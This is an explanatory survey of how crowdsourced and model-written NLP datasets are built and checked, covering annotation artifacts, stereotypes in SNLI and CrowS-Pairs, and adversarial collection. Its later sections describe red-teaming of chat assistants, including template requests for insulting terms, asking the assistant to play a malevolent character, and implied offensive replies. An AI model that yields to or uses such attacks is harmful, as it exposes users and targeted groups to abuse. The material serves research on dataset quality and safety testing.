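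The clearest patterns concerned gender. Captions about women led to hypotheses with words for gossip, smiling, swimwear and hairdressing, while captions about men led to words for engineers, cowboys, workers and computers. Girls were associated with dolls and cheerleading, and boys with fighting and playing outdoors. The associations for race, ethnicity and nationality were weaker, but Rudinger and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of less stereotyping, since many of those words are too rare in SNLI for the method to detect much. Another shortcut also obscured these associations, because many workers contradicted a caption that gave someone's ethnicity by naming a different one.

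Gender stereotypes appeared under all three labels but seemed strongest under the neutral one. Rudinger and colleagues suspect the instruction is responsible, because asking writers for something that might be true encourages them to guess what is typical of the people described.

Some pairs are much worse than these averages suggest. Workers used slurs for disabled people and for a man in women's clothes, described a woman's shorts with a sexual insult, and wrote that a Black man was in jail when the caption described him looking at meat outside a building. One worker, given a caption about Muslim worshippers, wrote that they were terrorists. Nobody knows why the workers wrote these sentences, but a reviewer of the paper suggested that some people asked for a false sentence may have thought they were meant to write an outrageous one.

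Most of these pairs would pass verification. The sentence about the worshippers is labeled neutral, which is formally correct because the caption neither confirms nor rules out the claim. Rudinger and colleagues dispute the argument that such a pair is harmless because it teaches the model only that the claim does not follow. They reply that a model may treat neutral sentences as about equally likely to be true or false, and that giving an accusation of this sort even odds of being true is already slanderous.

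PMI shows which associations are unusually strong, but not how many SNLI items contain a stereotype. The researchers acknowledge that the lists also depend on which words they chose to look up.

### Stereotypes on request

Some projects ask workers directly for stereotypes, usually to test models for them. The quality of the answers depends heavily on the instructions, even when workers know what the researcher wants. Hu and Strout (2018), in *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, paid workers $0.05 to name three stereotypes that a team building an image dataset might overlook. One worker entered "NO IDEA" three times, and 85 of the 522 answers (16%) were shorter than three words.

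Hu and Strout blamed their own instructions, which they thought were far too ambiguous. In a second version they asked for situations that a photograph could show, with a short explanation of each, and listed obvious examples to avoid. The share of very short answers fell to 5.4%, and the average time per task doubled from 188 to 377 seconds. The improvement in length may be smaller than it looks, because the second count covers 888 answers from 148 workers, six each, and so apparently includes the explanations, which people would naturally write at more length. Pay per task stayed the same, which at the new average pace came to about 48 cents an hour.

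For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) spent more on both workers and checks, paying workers at least $15 an hour. Each item in their dataset is a pair of sentences for testing language models. A worker writes a sentence that expresses or goes against a stereotype about a group historically disadvantaged in the United States. The worker then copies the sentence, changing only the words that identify the group, so that it describes an advantaged group. In one pair, the first sentence expresses surprise that a woman astrophysicist made an important discovery, and the second says the same of a man. A model with no preference would assign a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in half the pairs. The three models in the study did so in 60.5% to 67.0% of them.

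Left to themselves, workers kept writing about the same few kinds of bias. Nangia and colleagues offered a $1 bonus for every four sentence pairs that covered four different kinds, after pilots showed that they could not fill all nine of their categories without it. To discourage repetition, they also supplied optional opening sentences from fiction and short stories. Even so, about a third of the final pairs concern race, and a first name from an example in the instructions appears 17 times. That example seems to have had the same effect on workers as the one about two dogs in SNLI.

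Five other workers then judged each pair. It had to contain a stereotype or its opposite, the judges had to agree on which sentence was more stereotyped, and the two sentences could differ only in the group mentioned. A pair needed approval from three of six people, but the researchers counted its writer as one of the three, so two of the five judges were enough. The pair also failed if its approvers could not agree on the kind of bias. The researchers estimated that a pair would meet the criteria by chance 23% of the time. They collected 2,000 pairs, rejected 490 at this stage and two more later, and kept 1,508.

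Nangia and colleagues then gave 100 of the surviving pairs to five new judges and required a simple majority. Only 80% of the pairs passed. Some of the failures may be due to the stricter rule, which required approval from three people other than the writer instead of two. On the same test, 62% of pairs from StereoSet, a similar dataset, passed. StereoSet's writers had to write about an assigned group and kind of bias, while CrowS-Pairs let its writers choose. Many of the assigned groups were nationalities, and Nangia and colleagues think that workers struggled to produce a recognisable stereotype for some of them.

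The researchers also read the pairs themselves and found 23 in which the sentences differ in more than the group, because one denies that women do something and the other affirms that men do. Comparing the probabilities of such sentences is a poor way to measure stereotyping. In a few other pairs, the supposed stereotype is a reasonable inference, as when a character with a typically African-American name is alarmed by members of the Ku Klux Klan.

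An outside audit by Blodgett and colleagues (2021), *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and two similar datasets. It found that the datasets often lack a clear statement of what they measure and leave much about the meaning of "stereotype" ambiguous or unstated. More votes per pair would not have solved this, because the judges would all have worked from the same vague definition.

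### Which changes to the task improve the items

Most advice about crowdsourcing comes from projects that changed several things at once. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) instead assigned workers at random to four procedures and collected about 1,500 questions from each. They used multiple-choice questions about a short passage rather than inference pairs, because people can agree on the best of four answers even when a question is slightly ambiguous.

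In the baseline, workers only wrote questions. A second group also wrote a few sentences explaining what reasoning each question required and why it was hard. The other two groups had a tutorial and three practice rounds. Workers received feedback after each round, and only the better writers continued. In one of these groups, experts graded the practice questions. In the other, experts graded the first round and the best workers graded the later rounds.

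Separate workers answered all the questions, and the researchers discarded the roughly 5% with no agreed answer. They measured difficulty by the gap between human and model accuracy, since a wide gap suggests that the questions are hard for models and not just badly written. The table gives this gap for two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, on questions where the human answers were unanimous. The last column gives RoBERTa's accuracy on a partial-input test like the hypothesis-only one, in which it received the passage and the four answers but not the question. Random guessing would score 25%.

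| Procedure | Cost per question | Gap, RoBERTa (points) | Gap, UnifiedQA (points) | RoBERTa's accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 69.9% |
| Written justification | $2.00 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 57.9% |
| Feedback from the crowd | $5.00 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 57.7% |
| Feedback from experts | $3.76 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 52.0% |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models and left the fewest clues. The unanimous subsets have only 271 to 340 questions, so the extra gap for UnifiedQA amounts to about ten questions. The difference for RoBERTa is easier to trust because it is larger.

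Asking for justifications did not make the questions harder. In a sample of 100 justifications, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial remarks that would fit any question. The partial-input score did fall, so the request may have had some effect on how people wrote. Nangia and colleagues leave open whether justifications would work if the developer also removed workers who submit trivial ones.

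Crowd feedback cost the most and gave inconsistent results. Unreliable grading probably caused the inconsistency. Experts agreed with one another reasonably well when they scored questions (0.65 on a chance-corrected scale), but the promoted workers agreed much less (0.33), so the procedure selected and advised writers using noisy scores. Difficulty in this group rose most between the first and second rounds, after the only stage that experts had graded.

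The expert-trained group wrote better questions, but people disagreed more about them, and 15% were generic ones that would suit any passage, such as asking for its main point, compared with 3% in the baseline. The difficulty came more from subtle wrong answers than from original questions. When the researchers trained a model on each set and tested it on the others, no set was clearly better as training data, even though some had harder questions. They caution that 1,500 questions may be too few to show a difference.

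The trial also doesn't show whether teaching or selection produced the result, because expert grading was used both to show workers how to improve and to decide who stayed. A developer who wants to save money would like to know which, since a screening test is much cheaper than repeated personal feedback.

Expert feedback costs less per question in a larger dataset, because training is mostly a one-off expense. Including the experts' time raises the cost to $4.23 per question, about $2.50 more than the baseline, but each question written after training costs $1.75, the same as the baseline. If the same writers went on to produce ten times as many questions, the extra cost would fall to about 25 cents per question. However, a few trained people would then write everything, and the model might learn their habits, as happened with OpenBookQA. To avoid this, Nangia and colleagues kept enough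 writers in the final round to prevent a handful from dominating.

### The same task given to language models

A language model doesn't get tired or bored and costs little per sentence, so it could in principle write more and better items. Proebsting and Poliak tested this by giving three models (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the training premises, which made about 133,600 pairs per model.

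The researchers checked a sample of 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. Agreement was 89.7% for Llama 2 and 83.7% for Mistral. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

All three model-written datasets were worse than SNLI. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on them, compared with 72% on the human-written pairs. A simple classifier that used just ten words as clues scored above 60% on every model-written set, but on SNLI it barely did better than always guessing the most common label. GPT-4 most often wrote contradictions by putting people in the water. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its set, which has only about 44,500 contradictions.

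Language models used many of the same shortcuts as human workers, including vague words for entailments, invented motives for neutral sentences, and negation or sleep for contradictions. The overlap is so large that a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own. The models also copied from the examples in the instructions, as human workers had.

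The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models. The SNLI instructions told workers not to reuse sentences, but each request to a model was separate, so the model had no record of what it had written before. About 2,500 people wrote SNLI, while each model-written set effectively has one author. Proebsting and Poliak used one prompt and no filtering, though developers who generate data this way usually filter it. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones given varied prompts might produce less repetition.

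The model-written sets also contained familiar gender stereotypes, associating women with baking, shopping, babies and make-up, and men with sport, suits and fighting. In some sentences, though, both Llama 2 and Mistral associated "woman" with "scientist". Stereotypes about race were harder to find, perhaps because the models mentioned race much less often than human workers did. A safety dataset written by such models could therefore contain fewer offensive items, but also fewer examples involving the groups that most need covering.

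Crowd-written text is also becoming harder to separate from model-written text. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers on one summarisation task had probably used a language model to do it. A developer who pays for human variety may therefore get some of the same repetitive content that a model would produce, at a higher price.

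## Writing examples against a live model

Adversarial collection gives workers a reason to avoid stock sentences such as "The man is sleeping". A model trained on SNLI easily classifies these correctly, so workers earn no bonus for writing them.

### One round, step by step

In the third round of Adversarial NLI, for example, a worker was given a news report about a motorcyclist who had hit a lamppost and had to write something definitely true. The worker wrote that the lamppost was stationary, then saw the probability the model gave to each of the three labels. "Neutral" had the highest probability, so the attack had worked. The worker then explained why the model might have failed, pointing out that lampposts don't usually move.

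Two other workers labelled the sentence and agreed with the writer, which made it a verified model failure. For a sentence claiming that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, the first two verifiers disagreed, and a third confirmed the writer's label. When verifiers overruled the writer by agreeing on a different label, Nie and colleagues used the sentence only for training. They discarded sentences if the verifiers could not agree on any label.

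From the second round on, the researchers kept several versions of the retrained model and drew one at random for each turn, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single version. The work became harder as the model improved. Workers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second, partly because the limit on attempts was higher. The average time per verified failure rose from 3.3 minutes to 5.9, and the researchers raised the pay to match.

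### Why successful attacks contain more label errors

If each sentence has one correct label and the model's label differs from the worker's, at least one of them is wrong. The bonus is meant for cases where the model is wrong, but a worker can also cause a mismatch by mislabeling the sentence. Selecting the mismatches therefore collects workers' mistakes along with the model's.

Suppose a task has two labels, workers choose the wrong one with probability ε, and the model is wrong with probability e, independently of the workers. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the worker's label is wrong once the model has disagreed with it:

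P(label wrong | disagreement) = ε(1 − e) / [ε(1 − e) + (1 − ε)e].

In a hypothetical example, workers write 2,000 sentences and mislabel 100 of them (5%). The table shows the results when they write against models of different strengths.

| Model's error rate | Real model failures | Workers' mistakes that look like failures | Share of "successful attacks" with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 570 | 70 | 11% |
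| 10% | 190 | 90 | 32% |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 2% | 38 | 98 | 72% |

The workers are equally careful in every row, so the labels of the successful attacks get worse only because the model improves. Once the model makes as few mistakes as the workers, half of those labels are wrong. Real workers and models do not err independently, because a sentence that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If both make the same mistake, they agree, and the item does not count as a success. This makes the actual share of wrong labels lower than in the table. However, a worker who has failed nine times may try something vague, which raises ε.

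Nie and colleagues' figures for each round fit this pattern. In the first round, the model's prediction differed from the writer's label on 29.7% of sentences. Verifiers confirmed the writer's label for 18.3% of all sentences, leaving 11.4% unconfirmed. In the second round, against a stronger model, 8.1% were confirmed model failures and 8.5% were unconfirmed. The confirmed rate fell by more than half but the unconfirmed rate by only a quarter, so unconfirmed sentences rose from 38% to 51% of all apparent model failures. Their share stayed at 51% in the third round. By comparison, a majority vote failed to confirm the writer's label for only about 9% of the SNLI pairs sent for relabelling, under a slightly different rule. The unconfirmed sentences include ambiguous ones as well as plain errors, so 51% is not an error rate.

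Verification removes most of these mistakes if the verifiers' errors are independent. In the row of the table where the model is wrong 5% of the time, suppose two verifiers must both agree with the writer and each is wrong 10% of the time. About 77 of the 95 real failures pass, but only one of the 95 mislabelled sentences does. If a fifth of the mislabelled sentences mislead both verifiers, however, about 20 of them pass, and a fifth of the verified attacks have the wrong label. Adversarial writing may well produce such sentences, since wording that misleads a model can also mislead a hurried reader.

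In Adversarial NLI, the checks seem to have worked well. An expert who read 500 verified items from each round found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable. Nie and colleagues also compared equal amounts of verified and unverified training data. The verified attacks were much more useful, and in later rounds a model trained on the unverified items did no better than chance. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of checking, because most of the unverified items were failed attempts to fool the model, so they were easier as well as less thoroughly checked.

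### A randomised trial with one round

Adversarial items can have correct labels and still be poor training data if they cover the wrong things. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning workers to three groups. For each passage, the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, workers wrote five questions and highlighted the answers. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote without a model. Every group was paid a base of $0.75 for five questions, and workers could double that by fooling the model every time. The models were not updated during the trial, so it amounts to a single round of adversarial collection.

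Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 passages. To separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding, the researchers built three training sets from the passages where at least one question had fooled BERT. For each passage, the first set included the questions that had fooled BERT, the second an equal number drawn at random from all the adversarial questions, and the third an equal number of ordinary questions. Each set had about 11,300 training questions. The same procedure with ELECTRA gave three sets of about 14,600.

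They then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set. The table gives some of the results for RoBERTa, which no worker in the trial had tried to fool. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. Workers in an earlier project wrote the questions in the first two test sets to fool a model. The other test sets are existing datasets from various sources.

| Test set | Ordinary questions | Random adversarial questions | Questions that fooled BERT |
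|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Written to fool BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

Training on successful attacks improved scores on adversarial tests and usually lowered them on other tests. On 11 of the 12 outside datasets, RoBERTa scored higher after training on ordinary questions than after training on successful attacks. The exception, DROP, was itself collected adversarially. BERT's results were similar, with ordinary questions significantly ahead on nine of the 12 datasets and by more than ten points on six. BERT also gained less than RoBERTa on the adversarial tests, and on one of the three it scored lower after training on successful attacks (25.1) than on ordinary questions (30.1).

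Mixing the attacks with other data did not solve the problem. RoBERTa trained on 23,100 existing questions scored 38.6 on NewsQA and 47.5 on TriviaQA. Adding the 11,300 successful attacks made the training set about 50% larger but lowered the scores to 33.9 and 38.8. Adding ordinary questions instead raised the original scores to 44.2 and 48.0.

The random adversarial questions gave better results than the successful attacks on all 12 outside datasets. Kaushik and colleagues take this as a sign that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. The selection effect could also explain it, since successful attacks should contain more wrong labels, and the checks in this trial were too light to remove many of them. Other workers validated only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded a worker's output only if at least 20% of the checked examples were wrong, so a worker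 who got 15% wrong could stay. The trial did not measure the error rate in each set, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The attacks also covered a narrower range of questions. In the held-out sets of 1,130 questions, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 random adversarial questions and only 50 that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers gave up asking about them. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore saw few "when" questions, though users ask them often. Some workers ignored the instructions and asked puzzles about the passage itself, such as which number in it was one less than the largest. Most of those questions failed validation, but a few reached the final data. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit an existing question instead of writing one from scratch, to keep attacks closer to ordinary questions.

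### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues studied what happens when workers exhaust the model's easiest weaknesses and have to find new ones. A single round cannot show this, so they made the task small enough to repeat many times. Workers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects including sound, yellow fever and the death of Socrates. Each sentence was either definitely true given the paragraph or not.

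Three separate groups of just over 100 workers wrote sentences for 20 rounds. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, or 11,000 in total. One group wrote without a model, one wrote against a fixed model, and one wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Unlike in the question-answering trial, every sentence went through verification. The researchers kept a sentence if three workers who had not seen its label all agreed, or if four out of five agreed after a disagreement. They discarded any sentence that more than one worker flagged as spam or badly malformed.

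| Group | Sentences written | Sentences kept | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 11,000 | 7,684 | 30% |
| Fixed model | 11,000 | 7,102 | 35% |
| Retrained model | 11,000 | 6,911 | 37% |

Strict verification also discarded nearly a third of the ordinary sentences, so the incentive to fool a model raised the discard rate by only five to seven percentage points. The difference is much smaller than in Adversarial NLI because it is calculated from every sentence the workers wrote, including those that did not fool the model.

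For the test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 varied sentences about the same paragraphs without using a model. They removed 21 that crowdworkers often got wrong. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. Its progress then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial sentences kept improving. After 20 rounds, training on sentences from the retrained-model group gave 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary ones. The best model from that group was right 84.4% of the time, which implies roughly 79% for the model trained on ordinary sentences. Crowdworkers scored 93.2%. The fixed-model group did significantly better than the ordinary group and significantly worse than the retrained-model group.

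An adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because workers took longer to write and verify it. Ten adversarial rounds should therefore be compared with 20 ordinary ones on the same budget. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial sentences better value, because later ordinary rounds added so little. Someone who could afford only the equivalent of two or three rounds would have done better with ordinary sentences.

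To find out why the sets differed, the researchers cut them all to the same number of sentences and compared the text.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity of each sentence to its closest match | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
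| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that sees only the sentence | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share labelled true among sentences that mostly repeat the paragraph's words | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The larger vocabulary is weak evidence of variety, since sentences that are 20% longer will contain more different words. The similarity scores are more informative. Workers facing a fixed model wrote the most repetitive sentences, perhaps because a trick that worked once kept working. Retraining the model stops a trick from working soon after workers find it.

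Both adversarial groups left fewer artifacts but did not eliminate them. The balance of labels differed slightly between the groups, so the classifier's raw accuracy needs the same correction for chance as the earlier SNLI figures. With that correction, based on the label balance of each full dataset, the classifier did as well as if the sentence alone revealed the label in about 41% of ordinary items, 30% of items from the fixed-model group and 33% from the retrained-model group. Writing against a model reduced this share by about a fifth to a quarter, and retraining the model brought no further reduction.

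Adversarial data can also be too closely fitted to the model that workers attacked. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the three datasets. It reached 83.1% with ordinary sentences, 84.6% with those from the fixed-model group and 85.8% with those from the retrained-model group. The datasets rank in the same order as before, but the retrained-model group's sentences now reduce errors by 16% instead of 26% compared with ordinary sentences, so some of the benefit was specific to the original model.

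The advantage disappeared on other material. All three final models did about as well as the model they started from on MultiNLI and on HANS, a test set designed to detect models that rely on word overlap. Twenty rounds of adversarial writing had taught the model more about ten paragraphs but had not made it noticeably better at inference in general.

### How the two studies fit together

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The question-answering trial had only one round, and ordinary data was also ahead in the early rounds of the longer experiment. Neither study found a general benefit on outside tests.

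A likely reason for the remaining difference is how thoroughly each project covered its passages. The longer experiment kept about 700 sentences per paragraph, whereas the question-answering training sets had only three or four questions per passage. A paragraph on yellow fever suggests only so many obvious sentences, and workers without a model had presumably written most of them after a few hundred. After that, it was worth paying for an incentive to find something new. With thousands of passages, ordinary workers may not run out of useful questions for a long time.

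Retraining cannot explain the whole difference, because even the fixed-model group's data eventually overtook ordinary data. Verification probably also contributed. The longer experiment checked every sentence, while the question-answering trial included most questions without checking them, so the selection effect could do more damage there.

Adversarial NLI lies between the two, with three rounds and about 15 training items per passage. Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same amount of adversarial data. Accuracy on the first round's adversarial items rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most half a point. Mixing the two kinds of data therefore need not harm ordinary performance, although successful attacks did harm it in the question-answering trial. Testing the explanation directly would require running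 many rounds over thousands of passages, verifying every item and then testing the models on outside data.

*Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) applies a related idea to robots by having people interfere while a task is under way. A model trained on about a fifth of the resulting data was more robust than one trained on all the ordinary data. This result may not carry over to adversarial writing, whose main weakness is disputes about the correct label, because interfering with a robot creates no such disputes.

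The language experiments used models from 2018 to 2020, and current models make far fewer mistakes on such tasks. Because of the selection effect, a disagreement with a stronger model is more likely to be the worker's mistake. Each item may therefore need more verification now than it did then, and workers also take longer to find an attack that works.

### An early test on offensive messages

Researchers had used adversarial collection for safety before most of these experiments. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) adapted a method from computer security in which one team builds a program, another looks for faults, and the builders fix them. The program in this case was a BERT classifier, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, that labelled messages as safe or offensive.

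Crowdworkers tried to write messages that the classifier would label safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. They could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each. The points had no cash value, so the incentive was closer to a game than in later projects. The researchers collected 1,000 offensive messages, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process twice. In the later rounds, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

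For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without having to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained an obscenity, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial messages, which relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. In samples of each kind, bullying made up 60% of the ordinary messages and 28% of the adversarial ones, while attacks on protected groups made up 16% and 25%. An offensive-language filter trained on the ordinary messages would have learned mostly to detect insults that are easy to spot.

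The table compares the original classifier with versions retrained on each kind of message. It gives F1 for the offensive class as a percentage.

| Test set | Original classifier | With ordinary messages | With adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Offensive messages written without a classifier | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Messages written to get past a classifier | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

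The original classifier scored zero because every message in that test set had been selected for fooling it. The adversarially trained classifier made the large gain in the bottom row but did somewhat worse on ordinary text, mainly because it raised more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, it caught more of the offensive ones (86% instead of 82%), but 29% of the comments it flagged were harmless, up from 15%. This tradeoff may be reasonable for a public chat service with many hostile users, but it is less attractive for a system that is rarely attacked, where the classifier would mostly interrupt harmless conversations.

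In a final round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The average score went back up to 2.89 against the best of the retrained classifiers, because workers could now be offensive by implication. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own, but not as a reply to someone who has asked about hurting themselves. A BERT classifier given the earlier turns reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for one given only the last message.

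Context makes the labels harder to judge too. In one published example, a person says they love to read and the worker replies "reading the menu doesnt count". The dataset labels this reply as offensive, but a second reader could take it as a friendly joke. The classifier that passed it as safe would then be right, and the worker's attack would count as successful only because of a label error.

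## Defects in red-team conversations

In Adversarial NLI, a verifier can check a successful attack against the definitions of three labels. Workers who attack a chat assistant have no such definitions and can steer the conversation to any topic. Their attacks can therefore be more varied, but it is harder to tell which ones worked.

### Anthropic's collection of 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Xu and colleagues published Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to get offensive replies from three chatbots, the largest of which had 2.7 billion parameters. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues ran a similar task at Anthropic, in which 324 workers made 38,961 attacks on 12 assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. The assistants ranged from plain language models to ones trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless,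 and the workers did not know which one they were attacking.

Most of the workers (307) came from Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least California's minimum wage of $15. The other 17 came from Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000.

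For each conversation, the public dataset includes the worker's plan, the transcript, the success rating and an anonymous worker number. It also includes the lowest harmlessness score that a reward model gave to any reply in the conversation. Conversations that workers rated as more successful tended to have lower scores, but the scores varied widely among conversations with the same rating. The scores are a weak check on the ratings because the reward model learned from the same workers' preference pairs, so both measures could miss a kind of harm that many workers overlooked.

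### Templates and prolific workers

Some workers made many attacks by reusing one sentence. They asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter for some group of people, then changed the group or the letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, a worker could produce 520 attacks from the same idea.

Ganguli and colleagues blame the payment rule for workers' use of templates. Workers were instructed to be creative, but their pay for a set of five conversations did not depend on creativity or time spent. At $7.50 a set, a worker who used a template to finish in ten minutes instead of half an hour could raise hourly earnings from $15 to $45.

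The dataset's documentation warns that many of these attacks are redundant but gives no count. The researchers removed conversations that appeared to contain personal information but did not filter out templates, so developers who use the public data have to find them. Templates also distort the apparent range of topics. Discrimination and hate speech were among the five most common topics in a reviewed sample, but some of their share may come from a few workers repeating the same request.

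About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The remaining workers averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies.

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether these differences between workers could explain their main results on how hard the assistants were to attack. They fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline for success and adjusted for the platform and for how harmful the worker's plan sounded. With these adjustments, assistants trained by reinforcement learning still became harder to attack as they grew, and the hardest to attack at any size were still those that used the reward model to pick the least harmful of 16 candidate replies.

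This check supports the comparison between assistants, but it is little help in judging the attacks as training data. A model trained on them could still learn the habits of 50 people and do worse against attacks from anyone else, as models did with questions from new writers in Geva and colleagues' experiments. A developer could use the workers' ID numbers to repeat that test here.

### Disagreement about success

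To find out whether other people agreed with the workers' ratings, Ganguli and colleagues took 500 attacks on each of two 52-billion-parameter assistants. Three reviewers from Upwork read each conversation and rated the attack on the same scale from 0 to 4. Agreement among the three reviewers and the worker who wrote the attack was low, with a kappa of 0.32. This is partly because the version of kappa they used treats a 3 and a 4 as a full disagreement. When the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and the rest as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Excluding the writer's ratings raised it to 0.55.

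Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks across the whole dataset. If the same share of the reviewed ratings counted as success, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters would disagree on whether the attack succeeded in about 23% of conversations. Ganguli and colleagues describe the agreement as poor to fair, and say that it was similarly low for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Later researchers have used automatic filters to try to estimate label error in this dataset, which is distinct from disagreement between raters.

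Judging some attacks also required expertise. Most people can see that a reply appears to give instructions for making a weapon or an illegal drug, but few can tell whether the instructions would work. Adding reviewers from the same crowd might not help, because a reply that merely sounds dangerous could mislead them all. Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers flag conversations that need an expert.

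### Attacks that nobody tried

The workers chose their own topics, so the dataset covers only what occurred to them. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the assistants had been trained partly on code. In informal tests, they also found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the public dataset, such as asking the assistant to play a malevolent character.

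The researchers could have suggested such attacks in the instructions, but they wanted to encourage creativity and were unsure how much guidance to give. A fixed list of topics also has gaps. When the reviewers tagged conversations from a list of 20 topics, they often chose "Other".

The workers' backgrounds may also have limited the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 94 were white, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not test whether a worker's background affected the choice of attack or its success.

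More workers would probably add some new attacks, but Bot-Adversarial Dialogue offers little evidence of how many. Ganguli and colleagues thought their dataset was more varied than the earlier one, at least partly because it was larger, but they did not measure the difference in variety.

### Assigning the topic and the target

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind gave workers much more specific instructions. A program assembled each task from up to five parts: a rule for the assistant to break, how openly hostile to be, a kind of use to imitate, a topic of the worker's choice and, for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, a group of people to target. For example, a worker might have to ask for help with a story and, without being openly hostile, get the assistant to promote a stereotype about Asian women.

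Weidinger and colleagues had 225 workers produce 8,360 conversations in January 2024. These averaged about 16 turns, whereas most of Anthropic's had one to four. The researchers paid workers for their time, at a local living wage, so that they had no reason to rush.

Two other people then rated whether the assistant had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", and explained their ratings. For attacks on a group, these raters normally belonged to that group. Medical professionals rated conversations about medical rules, and fact-checkers rated those about public discourse. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator with the same kind of background read both explanations and gave a third rating, which the researchers kept alongside the first two.

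Arbitration differs from a majority vote because the third person sees the others' arguments. This can help if one rater noticed something the other missed, but it means the third rating is not independent. The procedure also misses some important disagreements, because "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one step apart. Two raters could therefore give opposite yes-or-no answers without the conversation going to an arbitrator.

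#### Compared with open-ended instructions

Weidinger and colleagues compared their data with samples of Anthropic's attacks, conversations from a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations that users of a Google system had flagged as undesirable. They used a language model to place similar conversations close together on a map, then divided the map into 20 themes. The table gives each sample's three largest themes and their combined share, calculated from the published counts.

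| Source | Conversations | Three largest themes | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3,767 | Help with malicious acts; creative writing and sexual content; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON contest | 3,883 | AI training and refusals; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% |
| STAR | 3,976 | Gender and race bias; racism; medical topics | 56% |
| Flagged by users | 3,165 | Advice; software and images; AI training and refusals | 55% |

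By this measure, the specific instructions did not make the attacks more varied. They did let the researchers control the subject, since the largest STAR themes are the ones workers were instructed to cover. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this control did not narrow the data overall, which broadly fits the counts. But the projects they compared used different assistants, workers and conversation lengths, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment. A fair test would randomly assign workers from one pool to open or specific instructions.

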